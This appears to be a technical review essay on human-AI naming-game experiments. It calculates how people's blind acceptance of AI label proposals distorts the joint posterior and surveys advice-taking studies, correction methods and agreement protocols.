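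Related experiments give some reason to expect a small effect. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, asked people to estimate the position of a dot and then let them revise the estimate towards a partner's. People moved less towards a partner who had ignored their own estimates, but this pattern disappeared when they believed the partner was a computer. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, used a similar task in which people estimated lengths, and also found no significant difference, whether people believed the partner was a computer (p = 0.121) or a humanoid robot (p = 0.093). The unresponsive partners still moved somewhat towards people's estimates, unlike an AI that refuses every label for 20 rounds.

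#### The yardstick

The agreement scores measure agreement with a joint posterior from the researchers' own model, which counts lightness twice. The AI used the same kind of model to form its labels, and the person did not. This may partly explain why the Metropolis–Hastings AI agreed with the joint posterior slightly better than its human partners did (0.765 against 0.728). The researchers attribute the difference to the AI applying the acceptance rule exactly, while people only approximate it.

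The scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. The last five rounds contain only five exchanges about each circle, too few to reproduce a probability distribution closely. In the three-sign example, five independent draws from the exact joint posterior would overlap with it by only 0.78 on average. If the evidence were clearer and gave one sign a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the average would be 0.86. The Metropolis–Hastings AI's score of 0.765 could therefore be close to the highest attainable score or well below it, depending on how ambiguous the circles were.

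Okumura and colleagues point out that even both sets of observations together may not determine the true categories, which would put the highest attainable accuracy, measured by ARI, below 1. They leave calculating that limit to future work. They also attribute part of the shortfall to people's imperfect acceptance and to labels that were still changing when the session ended.

### What the researchers claim about alignment

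In the June 2025 version, Okumura and colleagues present the experiment as a step towards aligning AI with people through interaction. They suggest that alignment could arise as people and AI build shared models, and that this might be more robust than giving an AI a fixed set of human values.

In October 2026 they described the connection as a hypothesis and stated that the experiment does not establish any alignment of values or goals. They now separate three claims. The experiment directly supports the first, that a person and an AI can arrive at labels closer to the joint evidence than those of an AI learning alone. The second, that the acceptance rule explains this result, rests on the theory. The third, that such exchanges could produce ideas beyond the two sides' combined observations, remains open. They also note that the images were simple and that extending the method to AI systems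 based on language models would be a major challenge.

For the wider argument, they cite *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), a theoretical paper led by Taniguchi. It proposes that AI agents pursue their own rewards plus a term that favours shared representations. It also argues that a society can be coherent without everyone agreeing, because several worldviews can remain stable side by side.

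The circle experiment did not test any of these proposals. The person and the AI both aimed to sort the circles correctly, and the researchers knew the true categories. When people disagree about values, there may be no true category to score the result against, and either side may gain by steering the labels in its own favour.

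## How far the measured behaviour shifts the joint result

In both experiments by Okumura and colleagues, people accepted too many signs that fitted badly. We can use the fitted line, a × min(1, r) + b, to calculate how this would change the joint result. Nobody has observed the resulting long-run shares in people, so we calculate them below from the published averages, assuming that the AI samples its proposals correctly and the person's percept stays fixed.

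### A ceiling on the person's evidence

Suppose the person's percept is R times as probable under B as under A, where R is at least 1. If they hold A, they accept B with probability a + b. If they hold B, they accept A with probability a/R + b. Under a valid rule, the first probability would be R times the second. Here, evidence of R to 1 counts in the long-run odds only as

(a + b) / (a/R + b) to 1

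If b is zero, this equals R. Otherwise, it can never exceed (a + b)/b, however strong the evidence.

| Person's evidence | Counts as, with an AI partner (a = 0.645, b = 0.201) | Counts as, with a human partner (a = 0.51, b = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 100 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Ceiling | 4.2 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

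The ceiling follows from a model in which a person accepts without looking with probability b, applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule with probability a, and otherwise refuses without looking. Blind refusals only slow the exchange down. The shift in the joint result depends on the share of blind acceptances among the remaining exchanges, b/(a + b), which is 24% for the human–AI averages and 49% for the two-person averages. The ceiling is one divided by this share.

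Blind acceptances change the distribution that the exchange converges to, and a longer session would not correct this. Okumura and colleagues describe people's approximate acceptance as noise that slows convergence, but that is true only of the blind refusals.

The exponent β introduced earlier describes how much weight a person gives their evidence. With the human–AI averages, evidence of 3 to 1 counts as if β were 0.65, evidence of 10 to 1 as if it were 0.50, and evidence of 100 to 1 as if it were 0.31. So a larger fraction of the person's evidence goes unused as that evidence gets stronger.

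This matters most when the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose there are only two signs, the AI proposes A nine times in ten, and the person's observation is 1,000 times as probable under B as under A. The correct share for B is 99%, but it would be 32% with the human–AI averages and 19% with the two-person averages. Once the AI gives A a probability above 81% (or 67% with the two-person averages), the person's evidence could not give B the larger share, however strong it was.

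However, the ceiling comes partly from fitting a straight line. Under the fitted formula, a person accepts a slightly absurd sign and a totally absurd one at almost the same rate. The circles and colour patches were ambiguous, and someone looking at a cat would probably reject "dog" more than four times in five.

### The three-sign example

The AI proposes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the person's evidence favours B over each of the others by 3 to 1.

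| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct joint posterior | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| Human–AI averages | 0.458 | 0.466 | 0.076 |
| Two-person averages | 0.519 | 0.394 | 0.087 |
| AI's evidence alone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With the human–AI averages, B's clear lead shrinks to almost nothing. With the two-person averages, A wins.

Because the AI proposes A twice as often as B, B leads only if the person accepts it at more than twice the rate of A. When the person's evidence favours B by 3 to 1, this requires a to be more than three times b. The human–AI averages barely meet this condition, with a at 0.645 and three times b at 0.603. Raising the baseline b from 0.201 to 0.22 would put A ahead.

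The two-sign formula gives exact shares here because A and C fit the shape equally well. If all three signs fitted differently, the ratios for the pairs could be inconsistent. Two steps of 3 to 1 should equal one step of 9 to 1, but with the human–AI averages the two steps together count as 4.1 to 1 and the single step counts as 3.1 to 1. No set of shares would then balance every pair. The process would cycle through the three signs more often in one direction than the other, and the shares would have to be calculated from the full table of transitions.

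#### When the AI also listens

The table covers an AI that always proposes. In a variant, a coin toss decides who speaks each time, the two sides keep one shared sign, and the person draws a fresh sign from their own posterior when speaking. If the AI follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule exactly, the human–AI averages give 0.416, 0.516 and 0.067, and the two-person averages give 0.459, 0.469 and 0.072. B now has the largest share with both sets of averages. When the person speaks, their evidence enters through their proposals, where b has no effect, so about half the exchanges move the shared sign back towards the correct shares.

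### What the averages hide

In the preprint of the two-person study, Okumura and colleagues list each participant's fitted values for each of the two sets of colours. The value of a is clearly more than three times b in only six of the 40 fits, and almost exactly three times b in two more. Those six fits come from five people, one of whom exceeds that ratio for both sets. So A would win with most of these participants as listeners.

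For the human–AI experiment, only averages and standard deviations are available, and very different groups could produce them. For example, if half the people followed the rule exactly and the other half had a = 0.29 and b = 0.402, the averages would match the reported 0.645 and 0.201, and the standard deviations would be slightly larger than reported. B would have its correct share of 0.5625 for the first half, and A would lead by 0.54 to 0.37 for the second, so neither half would show the near-tie calculated from the averages.

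Measurement error adds further uncertainty. As an earlier section showed, if the researchers' model gave the wrong ratio for one proposal in ten, a perfect listener would seem to have a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. The formula would then give a ceiling of 9 to 1 for a listener who has no ceiling. The error could also go the other way. For the coin-tossing listener, the formula would give A a share of 0.52, but the true share would be 0.6.

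The two-person result also depends on an interpolation. The fitted line predicts 65% acceptance at a ratio of 1/3, where Okumura and colleagues had almost no data.

### When small errors stay small

Statisticians face a similar problem when they can only approximate the acceptance probability, for instance because the data set is too large to evaluate in full. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (Alquier, Friel and colleagues, 2014) applies a 2005 theorem by Mitrophanov to such samplers. The theorem compares the approximate chain with the exact one by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of outcomes under two distributions.

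The theorem requires the exact chain to forget its starting point quickly. After n steps from any start, its distance from the target must be at most Cρⁿ, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. If the acceptance probabilities are wrong by at most δ on average, the two chains never differ by more than

δ × (λ + Cρ^λ / (1 − ρ))

where λ is roughly the number of steps until Cρⁿ falls to 1. The number of steps the chain has run does not appear in the bound. Errors in acceptance therefore do not pile up as a session goes on, provided that the exact chain mixes fast.

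In the three-sign example, the influence of the starting sign shrinks by a factor of 0.467 with each exchange. This allows C = 1 and λ = 0, so the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.467), or about 1.9. If a person's acceptance probabilities were all within one percentage point of the correct ones, the long-run shares would be off by at most 1.9 percentage points.

The measured errors are much larger than one percentage point. For the human–AI averages, the largest error in a single exchange is 0.14, when the person holds C and refuses some proposals they should accept. For the two-person averages, it is 0.22, when the person holds B and gives it up too easily.

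| | Guaranteed limit on the shift | Calculated shift |
|---|---|---|
| Human–AI averages | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Two-person averages | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The guarantee holds in both cases, but it is too loose to determine which sign ranks first, because the correct gap between B and A is only 0.19.

When the AI is confident and the person has evidence of 1,000 to 1 against the AI's view, the bound gives no information. The exact chain moves slowly because the AI seldom proposes B, so the multiplier rises to about 10. Multiplying this by the single-exchange error of 0.18 gives a limit of 1.8, but two distributions can differ by at most 1. Alquier and colleagues also cite a result for chains that mix less uniformly. It shows that the long-run error vanishes as the approximation improves, but it doesn't give the size of the error for a given approximation.

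*Neural Quantum States in Mixed Precision* (2026) derives a similar bound for samplers that compute with rounded numbers, and notes that an acceptance error for a move matters only in proportion to how often the chain proposes that move. In the naming game, a person's readiness to accept signs they have good reason to refuse therefore does little harm if the AI seldom proposes such signs, and the most harm if it proposes them often.

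Real sessions cover many objects, so the errors could add up. In general, the long-run error can be as large as the one-step error multiplied by the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the chain's state barely depends on where it started. *Second-order perturbation bounds for Gibbs samplers under strong spatial mixing* (Lin, Smith and Zhao, 2026) shows that for some samplers that update one variable at a time, the multiplier is only about the square root of the mixing time. In the simplest case, ten independent coins are each slightly biased, and the error in their joint distribution is about three times the error for one coin, not ten times. The result also holds for variables that influence one another if the influence fades quickly with distance. It may not hold for a naming game in which the parties are still learning what the signs mean, because every label then affects every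 other through the shared meanings.

### Advice from other people

Outside the naming game, psychologists have mostly found that people accept too little of what others tell them. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how far people moved towards an adviser's opinion in three studies and how much they would pay for advice in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion.

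*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) repeated the finding with 30 students and 15 questions about the dates of historical events. The students gave an estimate, saw another randomly chosen student's estimate, and then gave a final answer, with a bonus for accuracy. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance they moved from their own estimate towards the other student's. It averaged 0.27, so someone who dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and saw an estimate of 1830 would typically settle on about 1885. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, and the best weight for accuracy, calculated from the true dates, averaged 0.44. Yaniv attributes this gap to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

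In the naming game, a listener is right to give a proposal no weight as testimony, so this kind of discounting is not a mistake. Exaggerating one's own evidence as well, which corresponds to a β above 1, would distort the joint result.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found evidence that people give too much weight to their own judgments and confidence when they receive advice. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw the judgment and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, and then decided again. The researchers compared each final decision with the best one a Bayesian could make from the same information. The overweighting persisted in a second experiment, where participants were told how accurate they and the adviser were. Final decisions fell furthest short of the Bayesian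 ones with the better advisers.

An average weight of advice can also be misleading. In Yaniv's experiment, the weight was low (up to about 0.3) in 58% of trials, but in 22% people moved most or all of the way to the adviser's estimate. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that studies of this kind typically find a mean of about 0.3, and notes that such a mean can conceal a mixture of strategies. A person who ignored seven suggestions in ten and adopted the other three outright would have a mean of 0.3. If their choices were unrelated to fit, that person would have b = 0.3 and a = 0 in the naming game.

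The adviser's reputation also matters. Bailey, Leon and colleagues combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022). People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded good. A listener who weighted proposals by reputation in this way would be treating them as testimony, which counts the AI's evidence twice. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that reputations form quickly and are easier to lose than to gain. A few proposals that looked foolish could therefore change a person's standard of acceptance partway through a session.

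### Advice from AI

People accept some AI suggestions that conflict with their own judgment. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. It separated the cases in which a person's initial choice differed from the AI's. This avoids a weakness of the naming-game fits, which include proposals of a name the listener already used.

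In these disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, or about 29% overall. The overall rate is between the fitted acceptance rates for badly fitting signs in the human–AI and two-person experiments (20% and 48%), so the baseline in those experiments is not peculiar to naming games. However, 29% is probably too high as an estimate of b, because a person whose initial choice was a close call should sometimes switch under the Metropolis–Hastings rule too.

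Berger and colleagues explain their results with two quantities, how well people distinguish correct from incorrect advice and how willing they are to take advice in general. These resemble a and b, although a and b concern whether advice fits what the person sees, not whether it is correct. They conclude that people distinguish too poorly and also rely on the AI too little. The human–AI averages show a similar pattern, with people accepting 20% of the labels they should almost always have refused and refusing 15% of those they should have accepted. People can therefore underweight advice and still accept bad advice, but only accepting bad advice shifts the joint result.

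In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested two things that could raise b. They asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's explanations, which made them follow its advice more often, whether that advice was right or wrong.

Some participants saw two separate AI assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the AI more, although the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Showing a disagreement did not change people's decisions. Visible agreement thus increased baseline acceptance without improving sensitivity.

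*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. When they had access to AI advice, they almost stopped declining, even though the advice was usually wrong. Their answers were more often incorrect, and they were more confident in them.

In the naming game, a person with no evidence is right to accept the AI's suggestions. If every sign fits their percept equally well, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so under the Metropolis–Hastings rule they accept everything and the joint posterior is the AI's posterior. But the participants also followed advice that diverged from their own tentative beliefs, as a person with a high baseline would. When the roles swap, their added confidence could also lead them to propose the AI's answer back to it, which would count the AI's evidence twice.

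Rewarding accuracy led participants to seek the advice less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI to consult.

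## Correcting the human's acceptance, or relying on it less

The cheapest remedies for blind acceptance keep the naming game and change only what the person has to do.

### Choosing between two unlabelled signs

The AI could show the current sign and the proposed sign side by side, in random order, and ask which fits the object better. As in the fish experiments, people couldn't tell which option was the suggestion, so they couldn't defer to it. The AI would have to mix questions about many objects so that people forget which sign they chose last. If it proposes the current sign, as it does in 40% of exchanges in the three-sign example, it doesn't need to ask.

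The person has to choose in proportion to fit, which gives the Barker rule. In the example, an independent draw then takes 4 exchanges, 2.4 of which need an answer.

The benefit depends on why people accept bad signs. If they do it out of politeness or deference, the blind acceptances should disappear. If they are not paying attention, they will guess, and half of their guesses will favour the proposal. Suppose every blind answer in the fitted line becomes a coin toss and every other answer follows the Barker rule. With the two-person averages, evidence of 3 to 1 would then count as 1.7 to 1, up from 1.5. With the human–AI averages, it would count as 1.95 to 1, down slightly from 2.0, because some of those people's blind answers were refusals, which did no harm, and the new format turns half of them into acceptances.

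The format also does nothing for people who choose too consistently.

### Letting the person propose

If the person names a sign and the AI decides whether to accept it, the AI can apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule exactly. The person's baseline acceptance no longer matters because the person doesn't make the accept-or-reject decision.

However, the person now has to name signs in proportion to belief, which in the example means saying A, B and C 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. Most people asked to name an object would give their best guess, and someone who always says B would bring the AI to B permanently, whatever colour the AI saw. Guessing is about as harmful as when the person listens. If they name signs at random 35.5% of the time, the share of blind answers in the human–AI averages, the result is 0.457, 0.467 and 0.076, which is almost unchanged. The person must also name signs from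 their own percept alone, because a name that already reflects the AI's suggestions would count the colour twice.

The designer can ask people for percentages so that they don't have to randomise. The AI could still draw names from these percentages, but it would no longer need to. With equal priors, it can get the joint posterior in one step by multiplying the person's 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 by its own 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaling. This requires the person to give accurate percentages, which is a different skill from judging which of two signs fits better.

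### Calibrating the person's verdicts

Another approach is to keep the person's task the same and measure how they respond to proposals. The AI could first propose signs for objects whose evidence is known, such as members of categories the person has just learned. These signs would differ from the current one and cover several likelihood ratios, and the AI would estimate a and b from the person's answers.

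The estimates need many test items. With 100 very badly fitting proposals, the standard error for a baseline b of 0.2 is 0.04. In the three-sign example, B leads for a person with the average slope only if b is below 0.215, so even 100 items would leave the leading sign in doubt. The estimates also apply only if the person judges real objects by the same standard as test objects.

#### Why one verdict cannot be repaired

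Even if the AI knew a and b exactly, it could not correct a single answer. Suppose it switches signs with probability u after a yes and probability v after a no. For a sign that hardly fits at all, the person says yes with probability b, so the chance of switching is

u × b + v × (1 − b)

The balance condition requires this chance to approach zero as the fit gets worse. If b is above zero, that happens only if u and v are both zero, and then the AI never switches. The AI cannot tell whether a yes came from someone who looked unless it already knows how well the sign fits, in which case it does not need the person's answer.

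#### What repeated judgments can recover

Several independent judgments of the same proposal contain more information than one. A simple rule is to switch only after two yeses, which squares the acceptance probability. The table shows how much the person's evidence counts under this rule, calculated from the human–AI averages.

| Person's evidence | Counts as, with one yes | Counts as, with two yeses |
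|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 10.2 to 1 |
| 100 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 16.6 to 1 |

Two yeses overstate weak evidence and still understate very strong evidence, but they are close to accurate in between. In the three-sign example, the shares become 0.309, 0.639 and 0.052, so B leads clearly, though by too much. A majority vote is not a safe substitute, because three people who each follow the Barker rule would together turn odds of 3 to 1 into 5.4 to 1.

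With calibration, the AI can instead estimate the likelihood ratio itself. If a person with the average a and b accepts A in place of B 41.6% of the time, the fitted line gives a ratio of one third, which the AI can combine with its own likelihoods. The AI would need about 84 independent judgments to put the estimate two standard errors away from the point where A and B tie, compared with 32 from a perfect listener. One person asked the same question 84 times would remember their answers, so the judgments would have to come from different people or from sessions far apart.

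A similar correction works for people who choose too consistently. If the exponent β is known to be 2, the AI divides the long-run shares by its own proposal probabilities, takes the square root, multiplies by the proposal probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, this turns 0.176, 0.794 and 0.029 into the correct 0.375, 0.5625 and 0.0625.

Mathematicians have studied whether repeated judgments can produce an exactly correct decision without any estimation. *Exact MCMC for Intractable Proposals* (Kakkad and Vats, 2026) describes the *Bernoulli factory*, which turns tosses of a coin with unknown bias into a toss with some other prescribed bias. No such procedure can, in general, subtract a known baseline b from the person's acceptance rate, because it would have to refuse every time if the rate were exactly b. Any finite string of yeses and noes that leads to a switch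 at a slightly higher rate could also occur at b. An exact correction is therefore possible only if every sign is known to fit by at least some minimum amount. For much the same reason, no Bernoulli factory exists for the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which always accepts a sign that fits at least as well as the current one.

The Barker rule does have one, the two-coin procedure described earlier, but its search for a matching example can take a very long time. Vats, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) report a test problem in *Efficient Bernoulli factory MCMC for intractable posteriors* where each decision took 32 attempts on average, and the longest search in a run of 100,000 decisions averaged 1.3 million attempts. Before each attempt, their modified procedure has a small chance of giving up and keeping the current state. With that chance set to 1%, the average fell to 7.6 attempts and the longest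 search to about 600.

A person in the naming game could also give up a search for examples. This would leave the stationary distribution unchanged, as does any reluctance that is equal in both directions.

### Evidence from groups

A large experiment tested whether estimating people's biases and allowing for them works in practice. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling*, showed people 100 blue and green dots for one second and asked which colour was more common. Correct answers earned a bonus. Some people also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, which biased them towards seeing that colour. In the network conditions, groups of eight took part in sequence, and each group saw how many people in the previous group had chosen each colour.

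In the resampling condition, an algorithm estimated each person's bias from all their answers. It then weighted each judgment by the probability that an unbiased person would give that answer, divided by the probability that this person would. Someone might say "green" 60% of the time for a display that an unbiased person would call green half the time. Their "green" gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and their "blue" gets 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The next group saw judgments drawn at random according to these weights.

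| | Alone | Network | Network with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (2,400 people): chose the paid colour | 56.2% | 61.8% | – |
| First experiment: correct | 60.8% | 64.6% | – |
| Second experiment (2,464 people): chose the paid colour | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Second experiment: correct | 57.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% |

The resampling algorithm removed most of the extra bias that the network had added (p = 0.006) without using the correct answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly from the ordinary network's.

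This method is of limited use with a single person and an AI. It chooses among several judgments, so if there is only one, it passes that one on unchanged. It also assumed that the average bias was zero, which was reasonable because equal numbers of people were paid for each colour. If most users lean towards accepting an AI's suggestions, an average over users would contain the same bias, and the designer would need test items with known evidence.

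Groups can also approximate Bayesian inference without correction if each member follows a suitable rule. Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning*, analyse the two-step rule from the study of eToro users, in which popularity determines what people consider and recent performance determines what they accept. Anyone who rejects an option draws another. Suppose two options are equally popular, and people accept an option three times in four if it just did well and one time in four if it did badly. If only the first option does well in two successive rounds, its popularity rises to 75% and then to 90%, the same values that Bayes' rule would give.

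Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022) tested a similar rule in the laboratory in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*. In their first experiment, 600 people classified imaginary gems in three networks, each with ten generations of 20 people. Each person saw four new test results and the answers of a random member of the previous generation, and could ask to see another member's answers. A test was positive with probability 0.6 if a classification was true and 0.3 if it was false. They proved that the rule is exact in an infinite population, and they report that it approximates a substantial proportion of the data well. They preregistered the original analysis but added the comparisons with other models while revising the paper.

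An AI could borrow this rule by drawing proposals until the person accepts one. In the three-sign example, if the person always accepts B and accepts A or C one time in three, each accepted sign is an independent draw from the joint posterior, after 1.9 proposals on average. The person no longer compares each proposal with a current sign, but they need a fixed standard for how well a sign fits. Blind acceptance is as harmful as before. In the gem experiment, each generation also had new evidence. If the AI instead drew its next proposals from signs that the same person had already accepted, the shape would be counted again in every round.

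### Exchanging probabilities until they agree

A more radical option is to replace yes-or-no answers with stated beliefs. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their probabilities for some claim are *common knowledge*, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

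The proof averages over every situation compatible with what is common knowledge. The first person's probability is p whatever they saw in those situations, so the average over all of them is p. By the same argument, the second person's average is q. Since they share a prior, the two averages are the same, and p equals q.

They can reach the joint posterior by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. In the three-sign example, suppose the AI's only other possible percept is "not reddish". It would announce a probability of 0.30 for B if the object looks reddish and 0.35 if not. A person who knows this hears "0.30", infers the colour, combines it with the shape and answers "0.5625". The AI can work out the shape from that reply and agrees. This takes a few messages, but the person has to know exactly what the AI would say in each case.

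Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that such conversations need not be long. Two people need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring a constant factor, this is about 1,000 messages for agreement within 0.1 in 90% of cases. The number does not depend on how much each side knows, and two bits per message are enough.

People do not behave like these Bayesians. In an example from Aaronson, Bob says an event is 5% likely, and Alice then tells him she thinks it is 90% likely. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average. The students in Yaniv's experiment revised their estimates far less than this.

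The common prior is also a strong assumption. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the agents construct one using an algorithm that finds a prior compatible with everyone's beliefs whenever one exists, though it may not be the true prior.

#### Agreement without full Bayesian reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition on track records. In each of a long series of cases, a person and an AI take turns stating the probability of an event, then learn whether it happened. The condition, *conversation calibration*, must hold for both sides in every round. For example, across all cases in which the AI has just said 0.3 and the person replies 0.6, the event must happen 60% of the time. The condition depends only on the last two messages, so neither side has to reason about the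 whole conversation.

The person can also give simpler feedback by naming the action they would take, such as a particular treatment. The probabilities behind the choice must then be unbiased, given that choice and the AI's last suggestion. This version allows people to state their best guess every time, which would not work in the naming game.

| | Naming game | Exchanging probabilities | Exchanging best choices |
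|---|---|---|---|
| The person's answer | Yes or no | A probability | An action |
| Correct answers needed | Never | After every case | After every case |
| Rounds that suffice | No fixed number | About 1/(ε²δ) | About 1/(εδ) |
| Rounds for ε = δ = 0.1 | No fixed number | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| What is guaranteed | Long-run shares equal the joint posterior | Agreement in most cases, with lower squared error than either side's first answer | Agreement in most cases, with better decisions than either side's first answer |

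Collina and colleagues also show how to convert any predictive model into one that meets the condition, whatever the person does. Their bound requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which is a billion for the values in the table. This worst-case figure allows for cases chosen by an adversary, but it suggests the guarantee suits a system with many users better than one person labelling ten objects. The person must also be calibrated, which no algorithm can enforce.

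Blind acceptance is much less of a problem for calibration than for the naming game. If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, a person who repeats them is calibrated too. The two sides then agree immediately, and the error is no higher than the AI's, but the person's evidence has contributed nothing.

#### When agreement reaches the joint posterior

Even perfect Bayesians can therefore agree while leaving much of their evidence unpooled. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two random bits. Alice sees one, Bob sees the other, and they want to know whether the bits differ. Each announces a probability of one half, so they agree at once, although they could work out the answer from both bits. The naming game would fail here too. Each bit is equally likely whether or not the two differ, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the shares stay at one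 half. The bits also violate the game's assumption that the percepts are independent given the sign.

If that assumption holds and the parties share a prior, they can reach the joint posterior by stating beliefs in full. The AI's probabilities for all the signs contain everything its percept reveals about them, so one message is enough. The person multiplies these probabilities by their own likelihoods and rescales. A probability for B alone could leave out what the AI knows about A and C.

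For other cases, Collina and colleagues replace the joint posterior with a weaker benchmark, the best predictor in a chosen class of predictors that use both sides' observations. Their main condition is that whenever a predictor in the class beats a constant guess, at least one side can also beat that guess, even if only slightly, using its own observations alone. Linear predictors, which add up a score for each observation, satisfy this condition, but the example of the two bits violates it.

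The parties must also meet a stronger requirement than calibration. Among cases with the same last two messages, each party must predict at least as well as every rule in its own class. If both do, and the conversations are long enough, their average squared error approaches or falls below that of the best joint predictor in the class. When Bayesians with a common prior agree, they are guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the best linear predictor whose scores stay within a size limit, whatever the prior is. A single exchange of predictions is provably not always enough, even when the best predictors are linear.

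This benchmark is closer to the joint posterior in some problems than in others. In the three-sign example, when the object is reddish and elongated, the best linear predictor gives B a probability of 0.571, and the exact value is 0.5625. For the two random bits, the best linear predictor always gives one half.
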